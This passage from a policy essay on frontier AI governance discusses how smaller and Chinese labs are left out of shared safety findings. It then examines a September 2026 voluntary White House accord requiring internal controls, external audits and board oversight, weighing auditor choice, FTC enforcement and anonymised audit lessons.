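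Smaller labs already have grounds for complaint about how the government makes its own rules, because they can't follow rules they aren't allowed to read. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss the review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House kept the resulting voluntary framework private and that smaller labs were unhappy about this.

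Chinese labs are the most excluded. None belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and an American lab that privately sent them technical details might break export-control rules. Publishing is the only practical way for most safety findings to reach them, so DeepSeek and Z.ai must do without findings that American labs share only with each other. Their models are only months behind the frontier, and Forum members would share the consequences if one of those models failed seriously.

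### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sets out the four things a signatory must do:

1. Put internal controls in place to monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. Give an internal team the power to make the controls work.
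3. Have an external auditor evaluate the first two.
4. Have an independent committee of its board oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

None of these pools research. A signatory could meet all four without paying into a joint fund or telling another lab anything. The accord deals with the fifth step between payment and use, where a lab already knows about a precaution but may not apply it. OpenAI's failure to act on early signs before the Hugging Face break-in was this kind of problem, and an auditor might have caught it.

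The Cato Institute welcomes the accord's flexibility, including each lab's freedom to choose an auditor that the government hasn't licensed. That freedom is also a weakness, because a lab can choose an auditor that asks easy questions. The planned standards authority could help by accrediting auditors, though the labs would then control the body that approves their auditors.

Because the companies made their promises publicly, the FTC might be able to enforce them by treating a broken promise as a deception of consumers. But the signatories still have little reason to promise more than they already do, and the FTC would have no promise to enforce against a lab that didn't sign.

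The audits could eventually add to the commons. An auditor that works for several labs will see the same mistakes more than once and learn which controls prevent them. If its contracts allowed it to publish those lessons without naming its clients, labs could learn from each other's failures without communicating directly. The labs would have to agree to this before the first audit, since each would have less reason to accept it once the auditor had found something embarrassing.
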